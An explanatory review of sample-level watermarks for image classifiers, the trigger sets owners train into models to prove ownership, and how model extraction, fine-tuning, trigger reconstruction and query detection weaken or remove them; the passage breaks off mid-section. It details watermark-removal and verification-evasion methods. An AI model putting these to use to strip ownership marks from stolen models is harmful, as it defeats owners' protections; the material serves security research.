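# Sample-level watermarks for neural networks: how model extraction weakens them and decision-boundary perturbation removes them

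## How a model is stolen and how a watermark is meant to show it

Watermarking a neural network means training a secret, recognisable behaviour into it so that its owner can later identify a stolen copy. In the form most relevant here, the owner picks a small set of inputs, assigns each a wrong label, and trains the network to return those labels while still doing its ordinary task. A network trained independently would hardly ever make the same mistakes, so a suspect network that makes them probably came from the owner's.

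Owners watermark their models because a good model is expensive to build and cheap to steal. The owner has to collect and label data and search for a suitable architecture and settings. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues note in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) that this search often costs more than the final training run. A thief who gets the model file avoids all of this expense, and one who can only send the model inputs and read its answers still avoids a surprisingly large part of it. The second kind of theft is harder for a watermark to reveal, because the thief ends up with a new network that may not have learned the watermark's wrong answers.

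### What a classifier computes

The models studied are mostly classifiers, functions that take an input, such as a photograph, and return one of K classes. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as "automobile", with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A model's domain data are the inputs it was built to classify. For a CIFAR-10 model, a picture that belongs to none of the ten classes is an out-of-domain sample, but the model will still assign it to one of them because it can only output those ten classes.

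A network computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a second set of learned numbers (the biases), and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function:

$$f_i(a) = g_i\left(A^{(i)}a + B^{(i)}\right)$$

Training adjusts the weights *A* and the biases *B*. The list of numbers that an input produces at a given layer is its representation at that layer. Two inputs with nearly the same representation get nearly the same treatment from every later layer, however different they looked as pictures. The last layer produces K numbers, the logits *z*, and a function known as softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

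$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The model's answer is the class with the highest probability. A service can return only that class (a hard label), the probabilities of all the classes (a soft label), or something in between, such as the top few classes with their scores. Soft labels are more useful to a thief. For example, a picture that gets 60% for "cat" and 35% for "dog" evidently lies near the border between the two classes, which the label "cat" alone would not show.

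A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so every possible image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, which the classifier divides into regions. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. Training examples fix the answer only at their own points and, to some extent, nearby. Elsewhere, the boundary's position depends on incidental details of training, and two networks with equally good test scores can disagree a great deal about unusual inputs.

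### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction exploits the fact that a deployed classifier will label anything. The thief first collects unlabelled inputs, preferably of the kind that the owner's model (the victim model) was built for. The thief sends them in and records each answer. Then the thief trains a new network, the copy model, on the resulting pairs, as if a person had written the labels. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss,

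$$H(y, f(x)) = -\sum_{k} y_k \log f(x)_k$$

where *f(x)* is the copy's vector of probabilities for input *x* and *y* is the victim's answer. With a hard label, *y* is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest; with a soft label it is the victim's whole vector of probabilities. Either way, each step of training pulls the copy's answers towards the victim's.

Extraction can take few queries. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model with 95.75% accuracy. A copy trained in the ordinary way on 4,000 of its answers reached 86.51%. Adding MixMatch, a method that lets a network learn from its own guesses about unlabelled images, raised this to 93.29%, and 250 answers were enough to reach 87.98%. They gave the thief the victim's training images without the labels, which is a generous assumption. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) give the thief less of the training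 data. Their thief has 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, adds pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection, and may send 25,000 queries. One such attack on a victim with 93.55% accuracy still produced a copy with 89.97%.

There are two ways to score a copy. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the victim, right or wrong:

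$$\mathrm{FID}(F_s, F_v) = \frac{100}{N_t}\sum_{x \in D_t} \mathbf{1}\left(F_s(x) = F_v(x)\right)\%$$

Here *F<sub>v</sub>* is the victim, *F<sub>s</sub>* the copy, *D<sub>t</sub>* a test set of *N<sub>t</sub>* inputs, and **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Accuracy has the same form, with the true label in place of *F<sub>v</sub>(x)*. Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the victim makes mistakes. If the victim labels a lorry as a car, a copy that labels it correctly gains accuracy but loses fidelity. Someone who wants a product to sell cares about accuracy, while the owner needs fidelity because the watermark consists of deliberate mistakes that the copy must reproduce.

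There is a limit to a copy's fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the victim, and that limit is much lower on unusual inputs. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker every advantage on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, including the details of the victim's training. Copies still agreed with the victim on only about 93.4% of test images, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Agreement fell to 67.1% on test images altered to fool the victim, and to 60.2% on random noise. High fidelity on a test set is therefore weak evidence of how a copy behaves on odd inputs, which owners tend to use for their watermarks.

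### From marked weights to marked answers

The first watermarks for neural networks were embedded in the weights. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) averaged the filters of one layer into a list of numbers *w* and created a secret matrix *X*. Row *j* of *X* gives one bit of the owner's message, which is 1 if the sum of the products *X<sub>ji</sub>w<sub>i</sub>* along the row is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes each sum towards the required sign. This barely affects accuracy because large networks have many equally good settings of their weights. With a 256-bit message, the test error on CIFAR-10 was 7.97%, against 8.04% without one, and the message remained complete after the researchers deleted 65% of the parameters.

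With this white-box method, the owner must see the suspect's weights to read the message, but a thief who runs the stolen model as an online service has no reason to show them.

In 2018 two groups moved the mark into the model's answers, where an owner can check it from outside, an approach called black-box watermarking. Both adapted the backdoor, an attack in which whoever trains a network secretly teaches it to misclassify certain inputs. At IBM, Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried three kinds of marked input in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*: training images with added content, images with added noise, and images unrelated to the task. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "trigger set" for the secret inputs and their assigned labels. Their trigger set was 100 abstract pictures,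 each assigned a random class, such as "automobile". They added two of these pictures to every training batch. The finished CIFAR-10 model gave all 100 their assigned labels and scored 93.81% on ordinary test images. A model without the watermark scored 93.42% and matched 7.0% of the assigned labels, roughly what guessing among ten classes would give.

VentureBeat reported in *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage* that the method could not protect against attacks that copy a model by querying it. The designers argued that this was not a major concern because earlier work suggested that extraction takes about 100 queries per parameter, or a hundred million for a network with a million parameters. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, extracted a network of that size with 20,000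 to 30,000 queries.

The owner and the attacker both relabel data. Before release, the owner deliberately assigns wrong labels, but only to the trigger samples. During extraction, the attacker has the victim model label thousands of new inputs, and these labels are about as accurate as the victim model itself. Because the attacker doesn't know the trigger set, the queries normally don't include its images, so their wrong labels aren't passed on directly.

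To check a suspect, the owner sends it the trigger set and counts. The result is the watermark success rate, or WSR:

$$\mathrm{WSR}(F, D_w) = \frac{100}{N_w}\sum_{(x,\,y_w) \in D_w} \mathbf{1}\left(F(x) = y_w\right)\%$$

*D<sub>w</sub>* is the trigger set, *N<sub>w</sub>* is its size, and *y<sub>w</sub>* is the label that the owner assigned to *x*. Some schemes use one label for the whole set, and others use a different one for each sample.

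A WSR is hard to interpret without knowing the rate for an unwatermarked model. Shafieinejad and colleagues use random guessing as the baseline and call a watermark fully removed when the copy matches the assigned labels no more than one time in K. But unwatermarked models can score well above or below that rate. For the four watermarks that Xiao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the WSR of unwatermarked models ranged from 0.96% to 17.53%, depending on the trigger samples. A WSR of 8% would therefore be suspicious for one of these watermarks but not for another. It is sounder to consider a watermark removed when the WSR is no higher than an unwatermarked model's on the same trigger set.

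A success rate slightly above that floor is not enough to prove ownership. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven watermarking schemes in their survey *SoK*, and they count a watermark as retained only when its success rate reaches a threshold specific to the scheme. A careful owner sets that threshold with a statistical test. Removal must also leave a usable model. Adi and colleagues point out that a thief could erase the watermark by setting every weight to zero, but this would also destroy the model.

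### Three situations after a theft

What the owner finds depends on how the thief got the model. In the simplest case, the thief has the weights themselves, through an illegal download or from a paying customer who passed the file on. The stolen model is then a copy of the victim model, including its watermark. The thief can still try to remove the watermark by changing the weights, for instance by pruning (deleting some of them) or fine-tuning (training the model further on new data). Adi and colleagues tested four variants of fine-tuning, allowing the thief as much data and as many passes over it as the original training had used. A watermark present from the start of training kept roughly the same success rate under all four.

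In model extraction, the thief trains a copy from random weights, using the victim model's outputs on inputs the thief chose. A watermark can reach the copy only through those outputs, so a WSR near 100% on the victim does not guarantee a high WSR on the copy. A watermark stored in the weights, such as a 256-bit message, cannot transfer this way.

In the third situation the thief extracts a copy and then tries to remove the watermark from it. The thief could only query the original model but has full access to the copy's weights, so every removal attack that needs the weights becomes available. Lukas and colleagues classify extraction and model modification as separate families of attack, since modifying a model requires its weights while most extraction attacks require only queries.

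Xiao and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations of black-box watermarks mostly tested whether the mark survives extraction and neglected this second step. The step requires little more from the thief. In the paper's experiments, the thief uses the same 5% of the training images (2,500 for CIFAR-10) first as part of the query pool and then to clean the model. The cleaned model should lose no more than about two points of accuracy.

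## Trigger samples with labels that do not fit them

A sample-level watermark consists of individual inputs, called trigger samples, each with a label that does not fit it. To make a trigger sample, the owner takes a source sample, may alter it, and assigns it an enforced label. For example, the owner might take a photograph of a dog, add a small white square and assign the label "ship". Some designs skip the alteration and rely on a well-chosen input. The label mismatch is the difference between the enforced label and the label the input would naturally get.

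Shafieinejad and colleagues give a formal version, which they adapt from Adi and colleagues. A ground-truth function *f* assigns each input its correct label, or the symbol ⊥ if it has none. The trigger set *T* comes with a second labelling, *T<sub>L</sub>*, which never returns ⊥ and disagrees with *f* on every input in *T*. For some small ε, the watermarked model *M̂* must satisfy two conditions:

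$$\Pr_{x \notin T}\left[\hat{M}(x) \neq f(x)\right] \le \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr_{x \in T}\left[\hat{M}(x) \neq T_L(x)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

The model has to be right almost everywhere else and wrong in the prescribed way on the trigger set.

### How owners build trigger samples

The simplest design adds one fixed pattern to many ordinary images and trains the network to give them all the same label. In Shafieinejad and colleagues' version of the logo watermark, the pattern is the word "TEST" in a 26-by-10-pixel box, at the same position in every image. The images come equally from all classes, and the owner picks the shared label at random. A noise watermark replaces the word with one fixed sample of random noise. Blend, originally a backdoor attack, mixes a faint pattern into the picture. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues,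 2025) puts a 5-by-5-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and labels them all as class 0. The trained network put 90.39% of images with the square into class 0. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 79.47%, about the same as without the watermark.

A pattern also works on new pictures, so the owner can add the square to fresh photographs and verify with those. But the network has to learn each of Adi and colleagues' randomly labelled abstract images separately, so the owner can verify only with those same images. One of the IBM designs also uses images from outside the task but gives them all the same label.

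Triggers can also be ordinary images from the training distribution with wrong labels. Namba and Sakuma's scheme uses such triggers, and it is one of eleven schemes that Lee, Song and colleagues tested in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Margin-based watermarking, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses random labels and pushes the decision boundary away from each trigger sample, so that slightly altered versions of the sample get the same label.

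Frontier stitching, by Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, uses inputs close to the boundary instead. As Lukas and colleagues describe it, the owner starts from a trained model and applies the fast gradient method, which changes every number in an image by a small step ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x H(y, f(x))\right)$$

Some of the altered images cross the decision boundary, so the model misclassifies them, although a person would often see no difference. Others stay on the correct side. The owner collects equal numbers of both, gives every image its original, correct label, and trains the model further until it returns those labels.

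MEA-Defender, by Lv and colleagues, also joins images from two classes into one picture and enforces a label for the combination. It is an entangled design, which means that it makes the network process trigger samples much like ordinary data. Another entangled design, EWE (entangled watermark embedding), by Jia and colleagues, adds a pattern to images of one class and enforces the label of a different class.

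### Why owners want the wrong label

If the owner labelled the marked dog image "dog", the same answer from a suspect model would prove nothing, because any decent classifier would give it. Lee and colleagues give this reason for using false labels, since a model without the watermark will very probably return the true label. Lukas and colleagues use "integrity" for the requirement that a model trained without access to the owner's model must not show the watermark.

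How well a wrong label meets this requirement depends on the design. With a pattern watermark, the true class is usually still visible under the pattern, so an unmarked model tends to give the true class and hardly ever the enforced one. This is probably why Xiao and colleagues' unmarked CIFAR-10 models gave the enforced label to fewer than 2% of trigger samples for Blend and MEA-Defender, below the 10% expected from guessing. EWE had the highest rate of the four watermarks. According to Lukas and colleagues, a model owner using EWE picks the two classes that the network represents most similarly, and an unmarked model is more likely to confuse such classes.

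Unrelated pictures have no true class, so the owner relies on an unmarked model being unlikely to match their labels by chance. If each of *n* pictures has its own random label out of *K*, an unmarked model matches all of them with a probability of about *K<sup>−n</sup>*, which is one in ten billion for ten pictures and ten classes. This calculation fails if all the pictures share one label, because an unmarked model may well put similar pictures into the same class, and that could be the class the owner chose.

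### What the exceptions cost

The network has to memorise answers that contradict everything else in its training data. Large networks have room for this. In Lee and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the logo, noise and unrelated-image watermarks each changed accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Other designs cost much more, as Xiao and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger pictures:

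| Watermark | Trigger samples | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 93.55% | 88.12% |
| Blend | 0.3% of training data | 93.55% | 82.59% |
| EWE | 5% of training data | 91.98% | 86.42% |
| MEA-Defender | 10% of training data | 85.93% | 74.36% |
| Margin-based | 10 samples | 73.77% | 76.01% |

Xiao and colleagues write that MEA-Defender and the margin-based watermark both reduce accuracy by more than ten points, but their own figures show that MEA-Defender loses 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and exceeds ten only on ImageNette. Ten wrong labels among 50,000 images cannot by themselves explain the margin-based watermark's 20-point loss. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the method's incompatibility with data augmentation, the usual practice of training on shifted or flipped copies of each image. The loss comes from making the memorised labels hard to remove,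 since memorising them reduces accuracy very little.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. Lukas and colleagues observed that networks with the logo watermark or EWE sometimes unlearned one class entirely. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, this lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1%, so they recommend measuring accuracy class by class. Giving all trigger samples the same label also unbalances the training data. Shafieinejad and colleagues' logo set made up 10% of the training images, so the chosen class had about 20% of all examples instead of 10%.

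A second cost concerns the shape of the decision boundary. Let *s* be a source image and *s′* the same image with the owner's pattern. The straight line between them consists of the images

$$x(t) = (1-t)\,s + t\,s', \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The model should output the true class at *t* = 0 and the enforced class at *t* = 1, so a decision boundary must lie somewhere in between, within a distance ‖*s′* − *s*‖ of the source image. Huang and colleagues' square changes at most 75 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so this distance is small for almost every image outside class 0 to which the owner might add the square. Ordinary networks also have boundaries close to their training images, which is why the fast gradient method works. A pattern watermark adds a boundary that lies in the same direction from nearly every image. Xiao and colleagues consider such boundaries the central weakness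 of sample-level watermarks, and their boundary perturbation attack targets them.

The distance from the trigger sample to the boundary also matters, because an attack on the watermark only has to move the boundary past that sample. Lee and colleagues measured how much they had to perturb trigger images to change the model's prediction. They compared the two watermarks that had best withstood fine-tuning, noise and unrelated images with two that had done badly. On CIFAR-10, the trigger samples of the more robust pair were farther from the boundary.

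They also offer a second explanation for the same result: the two sturdier watermarks use one label for all trigger samples, so the network can learn a general rule. Four watermarks are too few to distinguish between the two explanations. The logo watermark also fits the second explanation poorly. Lukas and colleagues describe it as using a single label too, yet fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 cut its success rate to 24.54%, while the noise and unrelated-image watermarks stayed above 99%.

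### Detecting that a model carries a watermark

Memorised exceptions may leave traces in the network that a thief can detect. Shafieinejad and colleagues tested this with a property inference attack, which trains a classifier to tell watermarked networks from unmarked ones. The attacker first trains many models for the same task, some with a watermark and some without. For each model, the attacker records the weights and biases of the first layer and the average activation of every layer on ordinary inputs. The attacker then trains the classifier, a small two-layer network, on these records, each labelled "marked" or "unmarked".

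The experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For the logo watermark, the attacker's network trained on 294 models and classified 33 others without an error. For the noise watermark, training on 113 models was enough for perfect classification. The marks were visible in the first layer, where the average weights differed in logo-marked models and the average biases differed in noise-marked ones. Shafieinejad and colleagues write that the attack works on all three schemes they studied, but they report no result for abstract images. These would be the hardest case, since they share no pattern that the first layer could detect.

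The attack also requires the thief to have correctly labelled data, the owner's embedding method and the means to train hundreds of accurate models. Someone with those resources has little reason to steal a model. At the training times Shafieinejad and colleagues report for logo-marked models, training 327 models would take less than a day on MNIST but more than a month on CIFAR-10. Their experiment also covered only models trained directly with a watermark, and a copy obtained by extraction may carry a fainter trace of it or none.

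Trigger reconstruction needs no collection of other models. For each class, the best-known method, Neural Cleanse by Wang and colleagues, searches for the smallest change that moves many ordinary images into that class. If one class needs an unusually small change, the method flags it as the target of a backdoor and uses that change as an estimate of the trigger. Neural Cleanse can detect a pattern watermark because the watermark places a decision boundary in the same direction from nearly every image. According to Shafieinejad and colleagues, it works only if the trigger is confined to a relatively small patch.

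Xiao and colleagues' results do not fit that rule neatly. On watermarked CIFAR-10 models, Neural Cleanse flagged a class for Blend, MEA-Defender and the margin-based watermark. It flagged none for EWE or for two backdoors they tested for comparison: WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and a composite of two classes. On ImageNette, it flagged a class for EWE but none for Blend.

Neural Cleanse did not always find a usable trigger in the models it flagged, either. After an attempt to make the EWE model on ImageNette unlearn the estimated trigger, the watermark success rate was still 99.61%, whereas the same procedure reduced it to 2.22% for Blend on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse may have flagged the margin-based watermark by mistake, because ten randomly labelled samples have no common trigger to reconstruct. The success rate of that watermark did fall to zero, but several removal methods that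 do not reconstruct a trigger also reduced it to 10% or less.

A thief who knows which scheme the owner used can search more narrowly. For each class *y<sub>t</sub>*, Lee and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to produce imitation triggers *x′* from source images *x*. Training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

$$R(x, x') + \lambda\, C(f(x'), y_t)$$

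*R* is low when the output resembles the scheme's triggers, and *C* is low when the stolen model *f* assigns the output to class *y<sub>t</sub>*. The weight λ balances the two. Training took 3 to 12 minutes per class. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the stolen model on the imitations with random other labels. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the noise watermark fell to 3.78%, compared with 99.14% after fine-tuning without imitations. With the logo watermark, the imitations were poor and brought no improvement. The method requires knowledge of the scheme and of the model's weights, but not the owner's trigger images.

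### Spotting the owner's queries

A thief can also leave the watermark in place and block the owner's test by trying to recognise trigger samples sent to the stolen service and returning random labels for them. Lee and colleagues simulated this with autoencoders trained on ordinary images, one for each class. They passed each query image through the autoencoder for the class the model predicted, then measured in three ways how much the rebuilt image differed from the original. They treated badly rebuilt images as triggers, setting the thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of the ordinary images used to train the autoencoders.

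The test used equal numbers of trigger and ordinary images, so guessing would be right half the time. The method reached at least 85% accuracy on 38 of the 55 watermarked models, which covered eleven schemes on five datasets. On CIFAR-10, it scored 98.62% against the logo watermark, 99.64% against noise and 100% against frontier stitching, but did about as well as guessing against unrelated images (49.73%) and EWE (52.47%). False alarms would do the thief little harm if only about one in a thousand ordinary queries from real customers got a random answer.

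Lee and colleagues conclude that only Namba and Sakuma's scheme is robust to this attack, because its trigger samples come from the same distribution as the ordinary training images. Their results only partly support this, since detection accuracy for that scheme was still 78% on CIFAR-10 and 85.5% on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. The label mismatch may explain this accuracy. If the model labels an ordinary picture of a dog "ship", the picture goes to the autoencoder for ships, which has never been trained on dogs and rebuilds it badly. A detector can therefore notice the mismatch between image and label even when the image looks normal. A detector can also examine the network's representations instead of the pixels, as Xiao and colleagues did when they tested the stealth of their class-level watermark.

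The thief could also skip detection and clean every incoming image, for example by blurring it. Of the eleven schemes Lukas and colleagues tested, blurring defeated only frontier stitching, and only on CIFAR-10. Blurring can smooth away the tiny pixel changes that frontier stitching's trigger samples depend on, but a logo survives it.

### Triggers without a source, and labels that are right

The argument about the boundary between *s* and *s′* needs a source sample, and Adi and colleagues' abstract images have none. An abstract image has no plain version that the model must put into another class, so training need not place a boundary close to it in a predictable direction. The image's label is still an exception to what the network would otherwise predict. If an unmarked network would classify the image as "frog" and the owner enforces "automobile", training has to move the boundary past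 it, and very similar images may remain on the frog side.

The size of the region the network assigns to a trigger picture probably depends on the labels. If similar pictures have different random labels, the network has to draw boundaries between them, but if they share one label, it can assign the whole region to a single class. Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Unrelated images with one label kept a success rate of 99.10%, while abstract images with individual labels kept 60%. Xiao and colleagues did not test their attack on Adi and colleagues' watermark, so the evidence that boundary perturbation removes sample-level watermarks does not directly cover it.

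Abstract pictures also satisfy the formal definition too easily. Their ground truth is ⊥, which the owner may not use as a label, so every label the owner can choose counts as a mismatch. The definition therefore doesn't help the owner choose labels that would be good evidence. The label that an unmarked model would give is a more useful standard. With ten classes, about one random label in ten will match it by accident.

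Frontier stitching does not meet the formal definition, because all of its labels are correct. The original model misclassified half of the trigger samples, so their labels do differ from an unmarked model's predictions, and the watermarked model is trained to classify them correctly. The original model already classified the other half correctly. An innocent model could therefore match half of the labels or more, and a model independently trained to resist small perturbations might match nearly all of them. Lukas and colleagues note that theory does little to predict how unmarked models will respond to watermarks built on such perturbations. The owner has to train a number of unmarked models and measure how often they match the labels before setting a threshold.

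## Why training on the victim's answers loses the watermark

A thief who trains a copy on the victim's answers to ordinary inputs often gets a good classifier without the watermark. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, set out the usual explanation, which has four steps:

1. The thief queries the victim with domain data, because those inputs teach the copy the task.
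2. The trigger samples lie elsewhere in input space, so no query comes near them.
3. The victim's answers to the queries therefore contain no information about the enforced labels.
4. The copy starts from random weights and has to generalise from domain data when it meets a trigger sample, as an unmarked model would.

On this account, the enforced labels hardly change the victim's behaviour on domain data. This keeps the victim's accuracy high, but it also means that a thief who copies only that behaviour doesn't pick up the labels. If this is right, a copy should match the enforced labels no more often than an unmarked model does, which can be tested.

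### A network with two inputs

Jia and colleagues illustrate the argument with a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is 1 if *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> > 1 and 0 otherwise. The owner's watermark is the answer 1 whenever *x*<sub>2</sub> = −1, a value that no domain input takes. The network has three hidden neurons, each of which applies the function *R(a)* = max(0, *a*). It combines their outputs into a score and answers 1 if the score is positive. The victim's score is

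$$s_v = R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1$$

On domain inputs all three neurons are active, and the score simplifies to *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1, which matches the task exactly. At *x*<sub>2</sub> = −1 the second neuron outputs 0 and the third outputs 1, so the score is *x*<sub>1</sub>. This is positive, so the model answers 1, as the owner wants.

Jia and colleagues then trained a copy on domain inputs and the victim's answers to them. Its score is

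$$s_c = 0.96R(x_1) + 0.54R(x_2) + 0.54R(x_2) - 1$$

On domain inputs this equals 0.96*x*<sub>1</sub> + 1.08*x*<sub>2</sub> − 1, which is close to the victim's rule. At *x*<sub>2</sub> = −1, both neurons that take *x*<sub>2</sub> as input output 0, so the score is 0.96*x*<sub>1</sub> − 1. Even at *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 the score is −0.04, so the copy outputs 0 for every *x*<sub>1</sub> and has lost the watermark.

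More queries would not have changed this. An unmarked network with the score *R*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *R*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) − 1 gives exactly the victim's score on every domain input, so the two return identical probabilities for all of the thief's queries. They differ only where *x*<sub>2</sub> is negative, and the thief has no data there. The copy's behaviour at *x*<sub>2</sub> = −1 therefore depends on its starting weights and on how training happens to go. A copy that gave *x*<sub>1</sub> a weight of 1.05 instead of 0.96 would answer 1 there whenever *x*<sub>1</sub> exceeded about 0.95. Such accidents are one reason unmarked models rarely have a success rate of exactly zero.

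### Which neurons respond to the trigger

In the two-input network, the neuron that carries the watermark also does part of the ordinary task. Larger networks may keep the watermark and the task more separate. Jia and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons on MNIST digits, some of which they marked with a white 3-by-3-pixel square in a corner and a changed label. They recorded how often each neuron was active on ordinary digits and on digits with the square. Different neurons responded to the two kinds of input, and fewer responded to the marked digits, probably because a square is easier to recognise than a digit. They reached the same conclusion with a deeper convolutional network, that the model splits roughly into one part for the task and another for the watermark.

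Such a split would explain why the thief learns so little about the watermark from the victim's answers. A neuron that outputs zero on ordinary digits contributes nothing to the answers on them, so the thief would receive the same answers without it. However, the experiment recorded only how often neurons were active, not how the answers change when a neuron is missing. The two-input network also shows that a copy can lose the watermark without any split. Whether the watermark survives extraction depends on whether the part of the network that recognises the trigger also affects the answers to the thief's queries. Entangled watermarks are designed to ensure that it does.

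### The first extraction tests

Lee and colleagues reviewed eleven early trigger-set schemes. Only the entangled one was originally tested against extraction, although the attack was already known when each scheme appeared.

Shafieinejad and colleagues tested three of the early designs this way in 2019. They gave half of each training set to the owner and half to the thief. The thief had the watermarked model label the second half, then trained a network of the same architecture on those labels, starting from random weights. On MNIST, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to 9.6% for the logo watermark, 8.5% for noise and 8.6% for abstract images, while accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. On CIFAR-10, the success rates fell to 8.1%, 3.4% and 20% respectively, and the copies lost up to 3.7 points of accuracy. The thief needed no hand-labelled images but saved no computing time. On CIFAR-10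 with the logo watermark, for instance, the attack took 244 minutes, while training the victim took 166.

Some of the abstract-image watermark on CIFAR-10 seems to have carried over to the copy, although Shafieinejad and colleagues describe the watermarks as fully removed. The copy matched 20 of the 100 enforced labels, while guessing would match about 10. If the owner assigned the labels at random, an unmarked model would match at least 20 only about once in 500 attempts.

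Jia and colleagues later tested a plain trigger as a baseline for their own design. Their thief was stronger, since it knew the victim's architecture and had the victim's training inputs without the labels. They subtracted the success rate of an unmarked model from every figure, so 0% means no trace of the watermark. On MNIST the rate was 99.98% for the victim and 0.31% for the copy. It fell from 98.67% to 3.55% on Speech Commands, a set of recorded words, and from 98.76% to 8.96% on Fashion-MNIST. The copies averaged 5.77% over six combinations of dataset and network. Two of the six are poor evidence about extraction because the plain watermark was already weak in the victim, at 19.9% on CIFAR-10 and 8.37% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

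Lukas and colleagues made a much broader comparison in 2021, testing eleven schemes against a wide range of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. No scheme withstood all the attacks. No single attack removed every watermark, but combinations of attacks did, and the resulting models kept a high accuracy. Several of the attacks train a new network on the victim's answers, as in extraction, but none of these removed every watermark by itself. The survey therefore supports the claim that a thief with several methods could remove any of the eleven watermarks, but it does not show that extraction alone is enough.

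### Hard labels and a fresh start

The clearest recent support for the argument comes from *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026). It studies an unusual type of classifier that turns each input into a very long vector, here of 10,000 numbers, and chooses the class whose stored vector is most similar. The paper compares three such classifiers with ordinary neural networks at recognizing digits, clothing, spoken letters and movements recorded by smartphone sensors.

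Each victim learned 50 triggers far from any domain data, each with its own random label. The triggers were geometric patterns for the image tasks and random vectors for the other two tasks. The thief held a separate fifth of the training data, asked the victim for hard labels and trained a new model of the same type on them. The copies agreed with their victims on 85% to 99% of test inputs.

Random labels make the result easy to interpret. An unmarked model matches each label with probability 1/*K*, however it tends to classify strange inputs. With ten classes, it should match about 5 of the 50, and the owner needs 11 matches for a result that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The neural-network copies did no better than an unmarked model would be expected to do on the two ten-class tasks, and stayed well below the threshold on the others:

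| Task | Classes | Matches expected by chance | Matches needed | Average matches of the neural-network copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 5.0 | 11 | 5.0 |
| Clothing | 10 | 5.0 | 11 | 5.3 |
| Spoken letters | 26 | 1.9 | 7 | 3.0 |
| Movements | 6 | 8.3 | 16 | 7.7 |

Verification also failed for every copy of a hyperdimensional classifier, in each of three runs. The simplest of these classifiers had learned its watermark poorly, so its failures add little evidence. The triggers were also about as far from the domain data as possible, and the argument should work best for such triggers.

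Poursiami and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the stolen neural networks on the same fifth of the data. Those models still matched between 49.7 and 50 of the 50 labels on average. The watermark disappeared when the thief trained a new set of weights. The images alone did not erase it, since both attacks used the same ones.

In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) found further evidence that extraction and fine-tuning work differently. They fine-tuned watermarked CIFAR-10 models until the watermark weakened, then trained them again on the owner's original data, without any trigger samples. This often revived the watermark, in some cases to 100%, but it did not do so in extracted copies. Ngo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves the weights near the victim's, so more training on the old data can pull them back. A copy trained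 from scratch has no earlier watermarked weights to return to.

### Queries from outside the domain

The argument assumes that the thief queries the victim only with data from its domain, but many thieves have little of it. The thief in Xiao and colleagues' experiments adds ImageNet pictures to make up the difference. Knockoff Nets, one of the attacks in Lukas and colleagues' survey, uses only pictures from another domain. Such queries could in principle fall in the same region of input space as the triggers.

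How likely the thief's queries are to pick up the watermark depends on how the owner assigned the labels. If each abstract picture has its own random label, a query would probably have to resemble one particular picture to receive its label. If the triggers are photographs of house numbers that all share one label, any house number in the thief's collection could transfer the watermark to the stolen model.

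*Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack* (Luan, Tan and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, February 2026) presents SSLExtraction, an attack that lets a thief use outside pictures and still lose most of the watermark. The thief first trains an encoder, a network that turns pictures into representations, without labels. Training pushes the representations of two altered versions of the same picture together and those of different pictures apart. To attack a CIFAR-10 model, the thief can train the encoder on ImageNet.

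The thief then chooses the *p* pictures whose representations *h* are most spread out, by maximising the sum of the distances between them:

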